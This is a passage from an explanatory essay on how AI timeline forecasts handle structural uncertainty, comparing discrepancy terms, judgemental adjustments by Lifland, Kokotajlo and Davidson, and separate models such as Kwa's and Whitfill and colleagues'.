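In the simpler model published by METR, Kwa calculates the median date for each value of one parameter while drawing the others at random, so the results don't rely on a single set of best guesses. The median depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, called β, and on how much extra capability AI needs to automate more tasks. Kwa says that setting β to 0.9, near the top of his range, delays the median only to 2034, and that it would pass 2036 only if both parameters were high. His graphs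 vary one parameter at a time, so they don't show how late the median would be in that case.

### Structures that nobody listed

All of these calculations cover only structures that somebody has written down. A modeller can reserve some probability for the rest, as Cotra did with her 10% on "none of these". Readers can then see the doubt, but they still have no estimate of when the milestone would arrive if an unlisted structure were right.

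A modeller can report a range instead of guessing a date for the structures left out. If the modeller gives A and B 45% each and reserves 10% for unlisted structures, the listed ones contribute a 48% chance of the milestone by 2035. The unlisted ones could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the total lies between 48% and 58%. The median likewise lies between late 2032 and mid-2035. Readers can see how much the missing structures could matter without accepting a guess about their dates. They still have to accept the 10%, which is hard to justify except by a general sense of how often such models turn out to be wrong.

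Statisticians have another method, which is to add a discrepancy term δ to the output:

actual date = model's date + δ.

A model can give the wrong date even if all its parameter values are right, because its equations are wrong. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for this error, δ. If δ averages 1.5 years with a standard deviation of 4, and is independent of the model's other errors, A's median moves from 2030 to mid-2031 and its standard deviation grows from 3 years to 5. Readers can see from these numbers how far off the modeller expects the equations to be, and in which direction.

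The distribution is hard to choose because nobody can compare a timeline model with past arrivals of transformative AI, the way engineers can compare a model of a bridge with measurements of many real bridges. The AI Futures Project's corrections to its April model, which delayed Lifland's median by more than two years, give some idea of a plausible size for the error, but they are a single case and don't include any errors that remain.

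In *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (2012), Strong, Oakley and Chilcott divide a model into smaller functions and consider the possible error in each. They then use sensitivity analysis to find which errors matter most, and improve the parts of the model where those errors arise. Their example is a model of the costs and health benefits of encouraging people to exercise.

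This would also work for a timeline model. Suppose the milestone is ten orders of magnitude of effective compute away and the model predicts growth of one order of magnitude a year. If the growth equation could be wrong by 20% in either direction, the wait is between 8.3 and 12.5 years rather than exactly ten. This skews the forecast towards later dates without anyone having to judge the skew separately. Asking about each equation might also have led someone to notice that the April model left out diminishing returns. But the method can only adjust mechanisms that are in the model, and an omitted mechanism with no related equation is still easy to miss.

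### Adjusting the forecast by judgement

The third approach is to change the model's forecast by hand. When Lifland published the December model, he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons were that the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes and limitations, and that it assumed data would improve in proportion to algorithms, when a shortage of data might slow progress.

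He had made a similar adjustment in April, and by December he thought his adjusted date looked more accurate than the model's. He wanted a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes this time because the new model was better tested.

Lifland's adjustment moved the median by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. A bell-shaped discrepancy term with the same effect on the median would not concentrate the change in the late dates nearly as much, whereas a forecaster adjusting by judgement can choose whatever shape they think is right.

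Allowing for structures left out can also move different parts of a forecast in opposite directions. Lifland forecast a later arrival for the automated coder but a faster takeoff after it. He raised the probability of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the AI Futures Model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Davidson's model includes hardware research and the wider economy, so modellers could eventually replace part of this judgement with equations.

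Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. He moved probability towards later dates out of caution, and towards earlier dates because of his intuitions and some private information. Outsiders cannot judge how much weight the private information should get.

Davidson kept a median of about three years for the takeoff but widened the 80% interval from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. He did this to allow for sudden jumps in capability, which would speed up the takeoff, and for delays in training and using AI, which would slow it. He said that he made the adjustment by eye and that his probabilities were still changing a great deal.

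These adjustments are easy to make and hard to check. Many of a model's parameters already come from the forecaster's intuition, so adjusting the result can let the same intuition influence the forecast twice. Publishing the figures from before and after the adjustment lets a reader who rejects the reasons for it go back to the model's result. Lifland published both, along with a list of the adjustments he had considered. If a forecaster publishes only the final number, readers can't tell whether the model gave 2032 or gave 2028 and was adjusted to 2032.

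### Separate models side by side

Another way to deal with rival structures is to build a separate model for each and publish the results together. Kwa's model works well for this because it differs from the AI Futures Model in many ways at once. It assumes no superexponential growth, never automates research completely, and doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation is

rate of software improvement = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

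where L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is computing power and S is software efficiency. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f reaches 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as much labour. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, this multiplies research output by only about 2.5. Most of the growth in output comes from computing power, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

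In a second equation, which determines f, the odds f/(1 − f) grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If AI could do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026, reaching 99% with 1/v in the middle of that range requires about two million times as much effective compute. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, this takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. Kwa's simulations give a median in 2032, probably because growth in computing power slows after 2029.

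Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought Kwa's simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than his model's forecast.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from different assumptions. They treat a system's time horizon as a function of effective compute, and assume that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments rather than on researchers. Since both compute and time horizons have grown at steady rates since 2019, they derive

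growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. If growth in compute halves, a doubling time of seven months becomes 14. Automated researchers can't speed up progress in this model, so it excludes a software explosion by assumption.

They tested one part of the argument on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as their model requires, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They consider this evidence limited. They also found that if human researchers mattered too, halving the growth of compute would slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

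Using OpenAI's projections, in which spending on compute starts to slow around 2028, they predict a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. Somebody who thinks a one-month horizon at 80% success is enough for an automated coder would get a much later date from this model than from Kwa's, even though neither model includes superexponential growth.

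The six curves that titotal drew through METR's data show how much forecasts based on the same measurements can differ. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
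| Exponential, at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Number of doublings grows quadratically | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential, at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

An average of these dates would be meaningless, even without the curve that never reaches a superhuman coder, because titotal gave the curves no weights. The table is still useful because each row's prediction can fail separately. Mid-2026 has passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the steepest curve but is little evidence about the slower ones. If titotal had published only a mixture, it would have been harder to see which assumption had failed.

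When rival views use different variables, separate models represent the dispute more accurately. To add Kwa's view to the AI Futures Model as a switch, a modeller would have to turn off time horizons, the full automation of coding and the separate treatment of research taste, then choose new values for many of the remaining parameters, so the switch would in effect select a second model. Adding Whitfill and colleagues' model would require another set of changes. Keeping the models separate also avoids inventing a weight when nobody has a good reason for one.

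However, agreement between separate models can look more impressive than it is. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses based on other timeline models and conversations, so his date of 2032 does not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues and titotal both rely on METR's time horizons, so an error in those measurements would affect both results. The models also forecast different milestones. Automating 99% of AI research, reaching a one-month horizon and replacing a company's programmers might happen years apart, so two models can give different dates without disagreeing.

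When a dispute concerns a single mechanism, one model with a switch or a shape parameter is usually better than separate models. Comparing Kwa's model with the AI Futures Model would not show how much superexponential growth matters by itself, because the two differ in at least half a dozen other ways. To find that out, Kwa would have to change only d in the AI Futures Model, then repeat the comparison with other settings to see whether the answer held.
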